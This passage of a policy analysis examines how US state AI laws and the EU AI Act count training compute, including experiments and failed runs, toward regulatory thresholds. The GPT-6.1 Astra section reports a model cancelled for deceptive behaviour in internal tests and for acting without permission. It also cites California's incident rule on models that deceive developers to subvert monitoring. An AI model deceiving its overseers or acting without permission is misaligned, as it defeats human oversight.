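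New York's law uses the same definition of a frontier developer but adds a duty that applies to development itself. In the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

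The law doesn't define "develop", but in ordinary English a company can be developing a product it never finishes. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, a large company that starts the example run in a New York data centre should therefore file by launch day. Cancelling three weeks later would not excuse a failure to file. The provision on missing statements refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines, and the company might try to exploit this drafting flaw.

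The company has a better defence in Illinois than in California, because Illinois's wording is "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and the company used only a fifth of the required amount. A regulator could reply that the phrase describes the run the company launched, which would have met the specifications if completed.

If the company finishes the model and keeps it for internal use, however, the model is a frontier model even though nobody outside the company can use it. California and New York also require a large developer to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

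| Duty in California or New York | Who owes it | Run stopped at 2 x 10^25 | Finished above 10^26, kept internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | Probably, until cancellation | Yes |
| New York disclosure statement | Large developers | Probably, until cancellation | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Large developers | Probably not | Yes |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Probably not | Yes |
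| Transparency report | All frontier developers | No | Only on deployment |

### Notifying the European Commission

Under Article 52(1) of the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission explains in section 2.3.2 of its guidelines that a provider can know this before training is complete, since providers allocate compute in advance. They should notify the Commission if the estimate they make before the large pre-training run is over the threshold.

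In the example, the planned total was twenty times the 10^25 threshold, so notice was due within two weeks of the estimate. The run then passed the threshold after 5% of the planned work, well before it was cancelled.

A run can require notice even if it never reaches the threshold. Suppose a company plans a 70-day run and estimates on launch day that it will use 2 x 10^25 FLOP. The company abandons the run on day 21, at 6 x 10^24 FLOP. Its notice was due by day 14. If it had stopped on day 10, it could argue that it no longer had anything to notify, because it now knew the model would not reach the threshold. The Commission could answer that the company had to notify "without delay", with two weeks as the outer limit, but it seems unlikely to pursue a company over those ten days.

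Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below the threshold must monitor its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if either reaches the threshold. The Commission provides no procedure for withdrawing a notice after a run stops early. The sensible course is to write to the Commission with the actual figure. The formal procedure for contesting a classification fits this case badly, because it is for models that meet the requirement but that providers argue present no systemic risk. A model whose training stopped at 6 x 10^24 FLOP never met the requirement, so its compute gives no basis for presuming that it is a model with systemic risk.

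It is less clear whether the company was a "provider", because under Article 3(3) a provider is someone who also places the model on the market. On a literal reading, nobody becomes a model's provider until its release, so the rule on early notice could almost never apply to a new model. The Commission's instructions make sense only if a company that plans to release its model in the EU already counts as a provider. They give much less reason to treat a company as a provider if it never planned to release the model there.

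### Research models and the start of the lifecycle

Article 3(63) creates a similar problem because it excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market. Every model is in development before its release, so the broadest reading would again defeat the rule on early notice. The exclusion more plausibly covers trial models and prototypes, but not a large run meant to produce a commercial model.

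The European Commission's guidelines support that distinction because, under them, a model's lifecycle begins only with the large pre-training run, which footnote 5 describes as "foundational". Training the three hundred trial models in the earlier example would therefore not start the lifecycle of the model they were used to design.

A very large experiment is harder to classify. A company might use more than 10^25 FLOP to test a new architecture with no plan to release the result. The footnote places only "smaller" experimental runs before the start of the lifecycle, but the exclusion in Article 3(63) depends on what a company uses the model for and has no size limit. The company therefore has a good argument for exclusion, provided its records from before the run began describe it as an experiment. Calling a failed commercial run "research" afterwards would be much less convincing.

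When a company plans to release the model, some of its duties can begin during training. Technical documentation and the public summary of training content are required only for models on the market. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the lifecycle, which starts before release. In the example, the company could have had to do this work from when the run passed 10^25 FLOP until it dropped its plan to release the model. The Commission doesn't explain what happens to these duties after a cancellation.

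### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also complete a model and decide not to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests and acted without asking permission. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to correct the behaviour.

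OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. If it exceeded 10^26 operations, GPT-6.1 Astra was a frontier model under California's law despite the cancellation, and the last column of the table applies. Even then, the reported deception might not have required an incident report. California's definition of an incident covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Engadget's account doesn't establish that the model's behaviour met these conditions.

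The training compute of any successor built on the same base weights would include the compute used to train those weights, as with a warm start. It would also include the compute from GPT-6.1 Astra's post-training if OpenAI starts from that version's weights instead of the base model. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model took 7 x 10^25 operations, the cancelled version's post-training took 2 x 10^25, and the successor's takes another 2 x 10^25. If OpenAI goes back to the base model, the successor's total is 9 x 10^25. If it continues from GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, the total is 1.1 x 10^26, which is over the state threshold.

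In the EU, the two versions might count as one model, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI had already released another version from that run in the EU, its duty to assess risks would have extended to GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator could also argue that the cancelled post-training counts toward the model's training compute because it updated "the model", even if OpenAI went back to the base weights. The better answer is that it doesn't count, because discarded updates add nothing to the released version's capabilities. But the Commission's broad idea of a model makes this less certain than it would be for two separate pre-training runs.

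OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, but doesn't say which base model the new version uses. The short interval makes an entirely new pre-training run unlikely, but OpenAI could have used either GPT-6.1 Astra's base model or an older one.

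OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. California accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information, which doesn't include training compute. In the EU, a provider's notice to the Commission must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

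## How much compute goes to work outside the final training run?

Companies that train the largest models rarely publish how much compute they used, and they publish even less about their experiments. The best evidence comes from company finances. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI published their study in March 2026, in a newsletter whose posts represent only their authors' views.

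A few open projects have published how many hours their chips spent on final runs and on everything else, which is closer to what a legal count needs.

### What three companies spent

| Company | Spending period | Release period of the models | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per $1 on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
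| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

A company pays for training months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. That lag may be about right for a final run, but the experiments behind a model can happen much earlier. When a company's spending is growing quickly, the total for any period also includes research for later, larger models. This makes final runs look like a smaller share of spending than they would if each model could be matched with its own research.

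The listing documents don't give the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu therefore started from estimates of each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted them into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second x utilisation x 3,600) x price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. They assumed the companies used NVIDIA's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million.

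Utilisation and price are uncertain, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws. For pre-training and fine-tuning, 80% of the draws put utilisation between 15% and 35%, and 80% put the price between $1.50 and $3. The run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.2 million at the cheap end of both ranges and $5.6 million at the expensive end. Each draw applies the same price and utilisation to all of a company's models, so errors don't cancel when the costs are added. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would make the same reinforcement learning about three times as expensive, which would raise the share for final runs.

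MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax hasn't published enough to estimate the model's compute precisely, and Denain and Wu's 90% interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. That is too low, because the calculation removes the cost of Hailuo's final runs but leaves its research in the company's total. Z.ai's true share is probably somewhat below 12.3%, because its total covers only fees paid to outside computing services and not the cost of hardware the company owns.

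The OpenAI estimate is the least direct. According to Epoch AI, it is based on investor documents from September 2024 that *The Information* and *The New York Times* reported on, and it includes projections for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024. If the period was three years, total research and development compute would be $6 billion instead of $5 billion, and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

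The largest final run in the OpenAI estimate is GPT-4.5's. Epoch estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With the same price range as before, the lowest values together give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the finding that most of the money went elsewhere doesn't depend on the exact size of this run.

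The 2024 share may not describe OpenAI today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, yet GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so final runs may have taken an even smaller share that year. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, but that includes compute for serving users. For Anthropic, Epoch AI separates research and development compute from other expenses but doesn't separate final runs from experiments.

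### Why these shares don't give a multiplier

It is tempting to conclude that if final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending, the full compute behind GPT-4.5 was about ten times its final run. But the share measures dollars, whereas the laws count operations. A company pays for a chip whether it is training a model, waiting for the next job or sitting idle while an engineer looks for a bug. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve more of this waiting, so a dollar spent on them usually buys fewer operations. If the company pays the same price for the same chips throughout, the conversion is:

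other FLOP / final-run FLOP = (other spending / final-run spending) x (other utilisation / final-run utilisation)

If final runs take 10% of the money and achieve 40% utilisation, while all other work averages 20% utilisation, the other work uses 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 times as many operations as the final runs. Total operations are then 5.5 times those of the final runs, rather than the ten times they would be at equal utilisation.

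Besides experiments, the other spending includes synthetic data generation, basic research and models the company never released. The EU's cumulative total would include the compute for private synthetic data but leave out much of the research, and an unreleased model has its own compute total. Denain and Wu also didn't count a model as a final run if a company served it to customers without a public release, though they doubt this changes the results much.

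The spending also wasn't all for one model. During the period Epoch matched to the $5 billion, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, several reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo. An experiment on learning rates might have helped all of them or none. Dividing the spending in proportion to the final runs would give every model the same ratio, but only because that result is built into the method.

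Some of the research a company relies on doesn't appear in its own spending, because another company did it. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works or train on the output of stronger models. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, can't settle the question.

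### What open projects report

Hugging Face's account of SmolLM3 is the most useful one for a single model because it separates ablations from failures. The main run took 276,480 chip-hours. More than 100 ablations took 115,200 chip-hours, or 42% as much as the main run. Pre-training ablations accounted for 69,120 of those hours, and ablations for mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data, accounted for 46,080. The restart and debugging after a failure took another 46,080 chip-hours, or 17% as much as the main run.

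In total, that is 0.58 hours of other work for every hour of the main run. This assumes the pre-training ablations lasted 15 days, as listed in the playbook's table. If they lasted 20 days, as stated in its text, the ratio would be 0.67. Neither figure includes post-training or the experiments done for it. Hugging Face also had less to find out than a team starting from nothing, because it already had a working recipe from its previous model and a design similar to Meta's Llama.

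The playbook also gives enough detail to calculate how efficiently a small experiment runs, which is rare. Its standard trial trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, using eight H100s for about a day and a half. Each chip processes 42,000 tokens per second. By the six-operations formula, that is 2.5 x 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 25% of the chip's peak, not far below the team's 30% target for the main run. If this trial is typical, experiments have low utilisation mainly because chips sit idle between them.

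The Allen Institute for AI has published two accounts of its OLMo models, and they give very different ratios of development to final training. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity used to develop and train a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, a ratio of 0.50.

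That ratio depends on what counts as a final run. The 913 megawatt-hours include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development raises the ratio to 0.66. The ratio in chip-hours is similar, at 0.70, since development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million total. But that total seems incomplete, because it leaves only 970,000 hours for the final runs. At 913 megawatt-hours, each chip would have drawn about 940 watts, more than an H100 and its share of the cooling can draw.

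*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 4.6 hours of development for each hour of final training for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The development figure covers hyperparameter searches, failed runs, data-mixture experiments and ablations, but the paper doesn't report failed runs separately.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (chip-hours) | Development (chip-hours) | Ratio |
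|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 21,293 | 278,342 | 13 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 1,947 | 65,322 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 11 |
| All stages | 1,485,329 | 6,849,712 | 4.6 |

Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the number of stages, because each has its own settings and data to test. The later stages do involve long searches followed by short final runs. But extra stages can't fully explain the increase, because pre-training alone has a ratio of 2.2, several times the figure for the whole earlier series.

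They also understate the increase by saying that development grew from about 50% of total compute to 82%. In the earlier study, development used about half as much compute as the final runs, or about a third of the total.

The Olmo 3 ratios also depend heavily on how shared research is divided between models. If the institute assigned all its development to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the ratio for that model would be 5.6, compared with 27 for the 7-billion-parameter one if everything were assigned to it instead. Neither would describe the work fairly, but the published totals don't show which experiments served which model.

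The table leaves out synthetic data, which the institute generated on another supercomputer whose chip-hours aren't comparable to H100 hours. Emissions allow a rough comparison because they follow electricity use. Generating the data caused 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and all the final runs together caused 647, so making the data took about as much energy as training the released models.

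Morrison, Smith and Strubell consider their 82% consistent with Denain and Wu's finding that 77% to 90% of spending went to work outside the final runs. The figures are less comparable than they look, because the companies' spending includes synthetic data and idle chips they paid for. Low utilisation in research would also make the gap smaller when measured in operations, not even larger as the Olmo 3 study suggests.

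The correction may be modest for Olmo 3. Development used 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the energy, so chips drew on average only about 8% less power during development than during final training. Idle chips draw much less. In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts, and they drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 for the chips generating those attempts. The institute's experiments therefore seem to have kept its chips nearly as busy as its final runs did, although power is only a rough guide to the number of operations.

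An older and simpler project had a much lower ratio. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* covers four Arabic language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Experiments on data, settings and scaling used 10.7 megawatt-hours, compared with 41.6 for the final runs, a ratio of 0.26. The developers expected energy use in this phase to grow roughly in line with model size.

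### Apertus and the hours around a run

Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, is the largest of these open projects. Its final pre-training run took about 6.74 x 10^24 FLOP and 6 million chip-hours, according to *Apertus* (2025). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours.

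The 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and the time needed to load weights. The developers estimate that, with these overheads, a well-prepared team could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. That is nearly 50% more chip-hours for the same number of useful operations, so the average speed per chip falls from 3.1 x 10^14 FLOP per second to 2.1 x 10^14. Even for a final run, then, an estimate of compute based on the chip time billed or booked can be much too high.

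Even production work can include discarded training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Apertus team ran two versions of reinforcement learning in parallel, one with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off and one that mixed training with reasoning on and off. The mixed version performed better, and only that one fed into the released models. Counting both as production would understate the share of discarded work.

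### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The company stated in the same passage that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. Many news reports in January 2025 still presented the figure as the cost of developing the model. The figure was reasonable as a measure of the official run alone, and it would be close to what a regulator needs under a rule that counts only the final run.

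### How wide the range is

In the open projects with comparable accounts, work outside the final runs used from about a quarter (Noor) to 4.6 times (Olmo 3) as many chip-hours or as much energy as the final runs. Both measures are closer to operations than dollars are. Model size doesn't explain the spread very well. The low ratios come from projects that measured mainly pre-training, and the SmolLM3 team also had a recipe that already worked. Olmo 3, which had the highest ratio, came from a research institute that tested many options at every stage.

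For the three companies, other spending was between 3.4 and 9.4 times the spending on final runs. If their other work achieved half the utilisation of the final runs, it used between 1.7 and 4.7 times as many operations. The one-half ratio is an assumption, and the Olmo 3 energy figures suggest that it could be too low for a developer that keeps its chips busy.

OpenAI is the only one of the three that was at the frontier, and its estimate describes 2024. The estimate supports the view that a frontier company, across all its models, performs several times as many operations outside its final runs as in them. It doesn't show whether the experiments for a particular frontier model used half as much compute as its final run or five times as much.

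## How far does one model's total move under each rule?

In an invented example, a company logs the work behind one language model as nine items, which together used 14.2 x 10^24 FLOP. The runs that produced the final weights used 8.5 x 10^24 FLOP, and everything else adds 67% to that. This is close to the proportion Hugging Face reported for SmolLM3 and far below the 460% for Olmo 3.

The company restarted from random weights after its first attempt failed. Its engineers studied their sweeps and data-mixture experiments before choosing the settings. The company has kept its synthetic data private.

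| Item | 10^24 FLOP | Plainest EU reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training that survives in the final weights | 7.8 | Counts, because it updated the finished model's parameters |
| Steps lost in rollbacks and replayed | 0.4 | Left out, because the lost updates added nothing to the finished model |
| Abandoned first attempt | 1.5 | Left out, because only lessons carried over |
| Sweeps and proxy models | 1.2 | Left out, because engineers learnt from the results and chose the settings |
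| Data-mixture experiments | 0.8 | Left out, because engineers chose the mixture |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.0 | Counts, because the model trained on the data and the rejects were part of making it |
| Failed synthetic-data experiment | 0.5 | Left out, because the company discarded the results |
| Post-training | 0.7 | Counts, because it updated the finished model's parameters |
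| Evaluation and red-teaming | 0.3 | Left out, because it was purely diagnostic |

### The EU totals

On the plainest reading of the guidelines, three items count. They add up to 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP, which is 5% below the threshold for systemic risk. The other totals come from changing one decision at a time about what counts.

| What the count includes | 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving parameter updates only | 8.5 | No |
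| The same, plus private synthetic data (plainest EU reading) | 9.5 | No |
| The same, plus replayed steps | 9.9 | No |
| The same, plus data-mixture experiments, if a program applied their results | 10.7 | Yes |
| The same, plus sweeps and proxies, if a program applied their results | 11.9 | Yes |
| All work intended to improve the model (recital 111 read literally) | 13.9 | Yes |
| Everything spent | 14.2 | Yes |

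The narrower rule that Erben and colleagues propose would also give the first total.

The plainest reading leaves the company only 0.5 x 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so a single additional item could take it over. Adding the data-mixture experiments alone gives 10.3 x 10^24 FLOP, adding the sweeps alone gives 10.7, and adding the abandoned attempt alone gives 11.0. The replayed steps alone aren't enough. The failed synthetic-data experiment alone would bring the total to exactly 10.0, which isn't enough either because the presumption applies only *above* 10^25.

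If a script had applied the data-mixture results, the company would therefore have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. It could contest the classification, and being only 3% over the threshold would help. But if the Commission rejected its arguments, the model would count as having systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines.

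If the company had started the second run from the abandoned attempt's weights, that attempt would add 1.5 to each of the first five totals; the last two already include it. The plainest reading would then give 11.0, which is over the threshold. This assumes that the second run was as long as before. If starting from the old weights reduced later training by 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP, the total would go back to 9.5, and the company would have used 12.7 overall instead of 14.2.

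### The same model at ten times the size

The state laws have a threshold ten times higher, so suppose a larger company used ten times as much compute on every item. Its model is far above the EU threshold however the compute is counted. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, whether it crosses the threshold depends on how a court reads "trained using".

On the narrow reading, only the runs that produced the final weights count. They used 8.5 x 10^25 operations, so the model is not a frontier model. The replayed steps probably count too, as part of the original training run, which brings the total to 8.9 x 10^25. Private synthetic data, the next most likely addition, brings it to 9.9 x 10^25. That is 10^24 operations below the threshold, and every remaining item is larger than that. Adding the abandoned attempt brings the total to 1.14 x 10^26.

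The total is 1.42 x 10^26 operations on the broadest reading, which counts everything. Evaluation and red-teaming are hard to describe as training, but excluding them only lowers the total to 1.39 x 10^26, so the model is still a frontier model.

The EU and the states treat replayed steps and private synthetic data differently, so a company that used its EU total for the California law would get 9.5 x 10^25 instead of 8.9 x 10^25. Both figures are below California's threshold, but for a slightly larger model, the EU total could exceed that threshold when the correct California total does not.

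### What the 30% margin covers

For a reported total of 9.5, the 30% margin that the European Commission allows is 2.85 in either direction:

9.5 x 0.7 = 6.65 and 9.5 x 1.3 = 12.35

So a report of 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true value from about 6.7 to 12.4 x 10^24. Every disputed item in the example is smaller than the margin on either side. The largest is the abandoned attempt, at 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP. Adding the sweeps brings the total to 2.7 x 10^24, still within the margin, and adding the replayed steps brings it to 3.1 x 10^24, which exceeds it. All five disputed items (replayed steps, abandoned attempt, sweeps, data-mixture experiments and failed synthetic data) come to 4.4 x 10^24.

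A single failed run could use more compute than the margin if the company noticed the failure later. The first attempt used 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of what the successful pre-training needed. If the team had stopped it 37% of the way through, the disputed compute from that run would have equaled the margin.

The measuring method can matter more than any of these items. If the company calculated its 9.5 from the architecture, and the hardware method gave a figure 1.4 times as high, the average difference that Erben and colleagues found, the hardware figure would be 13.3. They recommend that providers calculate both figures and take the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower one. Here it is 11.1, which is over the threshold. The Commission doesn't require averaging.

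Disputes over what to count matter even when they are smaller than the margin of error, because measurement error can go in either direction, while including another item always raises the total. If errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them are within 30%, the chance that the true total is above 10 x 10^24 is a little over a third for an estimate of 9.5 x 10^24, just under half for 9.9 x 10^24, and about two-thirds for 10.7 x 10^24. Counting the replayed steps and the data-mixture experiments, which are both well within the margin, is enough to turn a model that is probably below the threshold into one that is probably above it.

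### When the classification changes

The example generalises to any threshold. Let *r* be the disputed work divided by the work that certainly counts. If the certain work alone is already over the threshold, the dispute makes no difference. If it is below, adding the disputed work multiplies the total by 1 + *r*, so the classification changes only when:

certain work / threshold > 1 / (1 + r)

In the example, the certain work is 9.5 and the five disputed items are 4.4, so *r* is 0.46 and the right-hand side is 0.68. A model with the same mix of work could change category if its certain total were between 68% and 100% of the threshold. Below 68%, it would stay under the threshold even if every disputed item counted.

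The last column of the table gives the number of months a developer would spend in the range where the dispute matters. It assumes the developer's training runs grow fourfold each year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported for the largest runs.

| Disputed work, as a share of certain work | Classification can change from | Months in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% of the threshold | 0.4 |
| 13% (replayed steps and data mixtures in the example) | 89% | 1.0 |
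| 30% | 77% | 2.3 |
| 46% (all five disputed items in the example) | 68% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 460% (all development for Olmo 3) | 18% | 14.9 |

Real developers grow less smoothly than this because they train a large model only every few months or once a year. A company may therefore never have a model in a narrow range, but it would probably have at least one in a range that spans 15 months of growth.

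The 30% row also marks the point above which counting disputes exceed the permitted measurement error. A 30% error could bring an estimate up to the threshold only if the estimate is at least 77% of it. If the disputed work is less than 30% of the certain work, it can therefore affect only models whose classification is already uncertain because of measurement error, but if it is more, it can also change the classification of models that seemed safely below the threshold.

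At the companies that Denain and Wu studied, work other than final training runs cost several times as much as the final runs themselves. A rule that counted all of that work could therefore put a model over the threshold even if its final run used a fifth of the threshold or less. The EU guidelines and the narrow reading of the state laws avoid this by excluding most of that work.

Raising the threshold wouldn't remove the problem, because the calculation depends only on how close a model is to the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because the current one covers too many older models. That would put the first company in the example far below the threshold however its compute is counted, but the larger company would then face the same dispute under EU law.

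### Models near the thresholds

A few public estimates are good enough to show which models are close to a threshold. The most useful come from Epoch AI's list of large models, which covers releases up to about mid-2025 and grades each estimate by its precision. Epoch calculates some figures from a model's size and amount of training data. When a developer hasn't disclosed these, Epoch often infers the compute from test scores, which is much less reliable. In a check against models with known compute, the inferred figures were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, when its actual total was 7.9 x 10^24, which is below it.

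The table lists models whose estimated compute is below a threshold. The last column shows how much compute from other work, relative to the estimate, would put each model over the threshold if a rule counted it.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Threshold | Other work needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 x 10^24 | 10^25 | 59% |
| Apertus 70B, pre-training only | 6.7 x 10^24 | 10^25 | 48% |
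| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 x 10^24 | 10^25 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 x 10^24 | 10^25 | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 x 10^25 | 10^26 | 56% |

Several models are just above the EU line of 10^25, including Inflection-2 at about 1.0 x 10^25, Pangu Ultra at 1.1 x 10^25 and GLM-4 at 1.2 x 10^25. Counting more experiments can't change how the last two are classified, but a 30% error in the estimates could. Epoch also found 22 models that it believes are below the line, though it can't confidently rule out that they are above it.

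DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is the closest real counterpart to the example. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) doesn't give its training compute, so outsiders have to calculate it. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token, in this case 49 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, pre-training used 33 trillion tokens. With the active parameters in the six-operations formula, pre-training took:

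6 x 4.9 x 10^10 x 3.3 x 10^13 = 9.7 x 10^24 FLOP

Another trillion tokens would have brought it almost exactly to the threshold. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give 3.2 x 10^26, but most of that computation never happened. The formula is only an approximation for this design, and an error of 3% would be enough to change whether the model reaches the threshold.

Post-training could easily supply the missing 3%, but some of it may not count. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a unified model to imitate them. Under the Commission's exclusion for parent models, DeepSeek could argue that the specialists' training doesn't belong in the unified model's total. The imitation stage still counts because it updated the unified model's parameters. Running the specialists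 to guide that stage probably counts too, since the exclusion covers only their training. If these two amounts together exceed 3 x 10^23 FLOP, the model is over the threshold even if no experiments are counted.

The estimates near 10^26 are weaker. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is imprecise, and OpenAI released the model before California passed its law, so the model is useful only as an illustration. It would be well below the threshold on the narrow reading, but on the broadest reading it would be a frontier model if experiments and failed runs added 56% to the estimate. OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests that its other work used far more compute than that, although the work served several models. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 x 10^26 and a probable range of 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26, which is too wide for an outsider to tell whether the choice of rule matters.

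Many developers are far from a threshold. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models by continuing to train open models from Alibaba's Qwen series. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes training stages for the larger model that total about 4.6 x 10^23 FLOP by the Commission's hardware method. The company's other work would have to use more than 20 times as much compute to bring the total to 10^25. The paper puts the cost of the final run at under $450,000 and of all development at about $40 million, nearly 90 times as much. But the larger sum includes staff, outside experts and suppliers, so it is a poor guide to total compute.

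The EU total for the larger Thomson model would also include the training of the Qwen model it started from. The Qwen model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

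## Should experiments and failed runs count?

Legislators could settle most of these disputes with clearer wording, but first they would have to decide how much of a developer's other work, such as experiments and failed runs, should count. Industry, academic researchers and the European Commission have each published an answer.

### Three positions

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". It also leaves out recomputed activations and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, a figure that reappeared in the Commission's April 2025 draft. The association doesn't seem to have revised these principles. None of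 the 16 later issue briefs on its *Publications* page, the newest from July 2026, has a title about measuring compute.

The principle covers branches and versions "of a given model", so it doesn't clearly apply to a small proxy model or an ablation on a different architecture. The reasoning behind it does apply to both, since neither leaves anything in the final weights. The word "explicitly" matters because discarded branches still provide information. A developer who trains eight branches and keeps the best uses the results of the other seven, if only to rule them out.

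Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer spends on developing a model, apart from openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They reject three reasons for leaving something out. The first is that an operation wasn't needed in theory, such as multiplying by zero when part of the network is switched off. The second is that the work, such as curating a dataset, wasn't close to the model's own training. The third, usually given for discarded branches, is that the work wasn't on the path to the released model. They argue that in each case the activity was still an integral part of development.

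Casper and colleagues describe the Forum as representing industry interests. Their own paper isn't neutral either, because one of its three authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and the other two hold fellowships from it.

The Commission's test lies between these positions, since it counts whatever contributed to the model's capabilities but exempts lessons learnt by humans. The invented company used 14.2 x 10^24 FLOP in all its work on one model. The most straightforward total under the Commission's test was 9.5 x 10^24. The Forum's total would be 8.5 x 10^24, or 9.5 x 10^24 if it includes private synthetic data, which the brief doesn't mention. Casper and colleagues would count at least 13.9 x 10^24, and would leave out the remaining 0.3 x 10^24 for evaluation and red-teaming only if that work's sole purpose was to reduce risk.

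### Does experimental compute predict capability?

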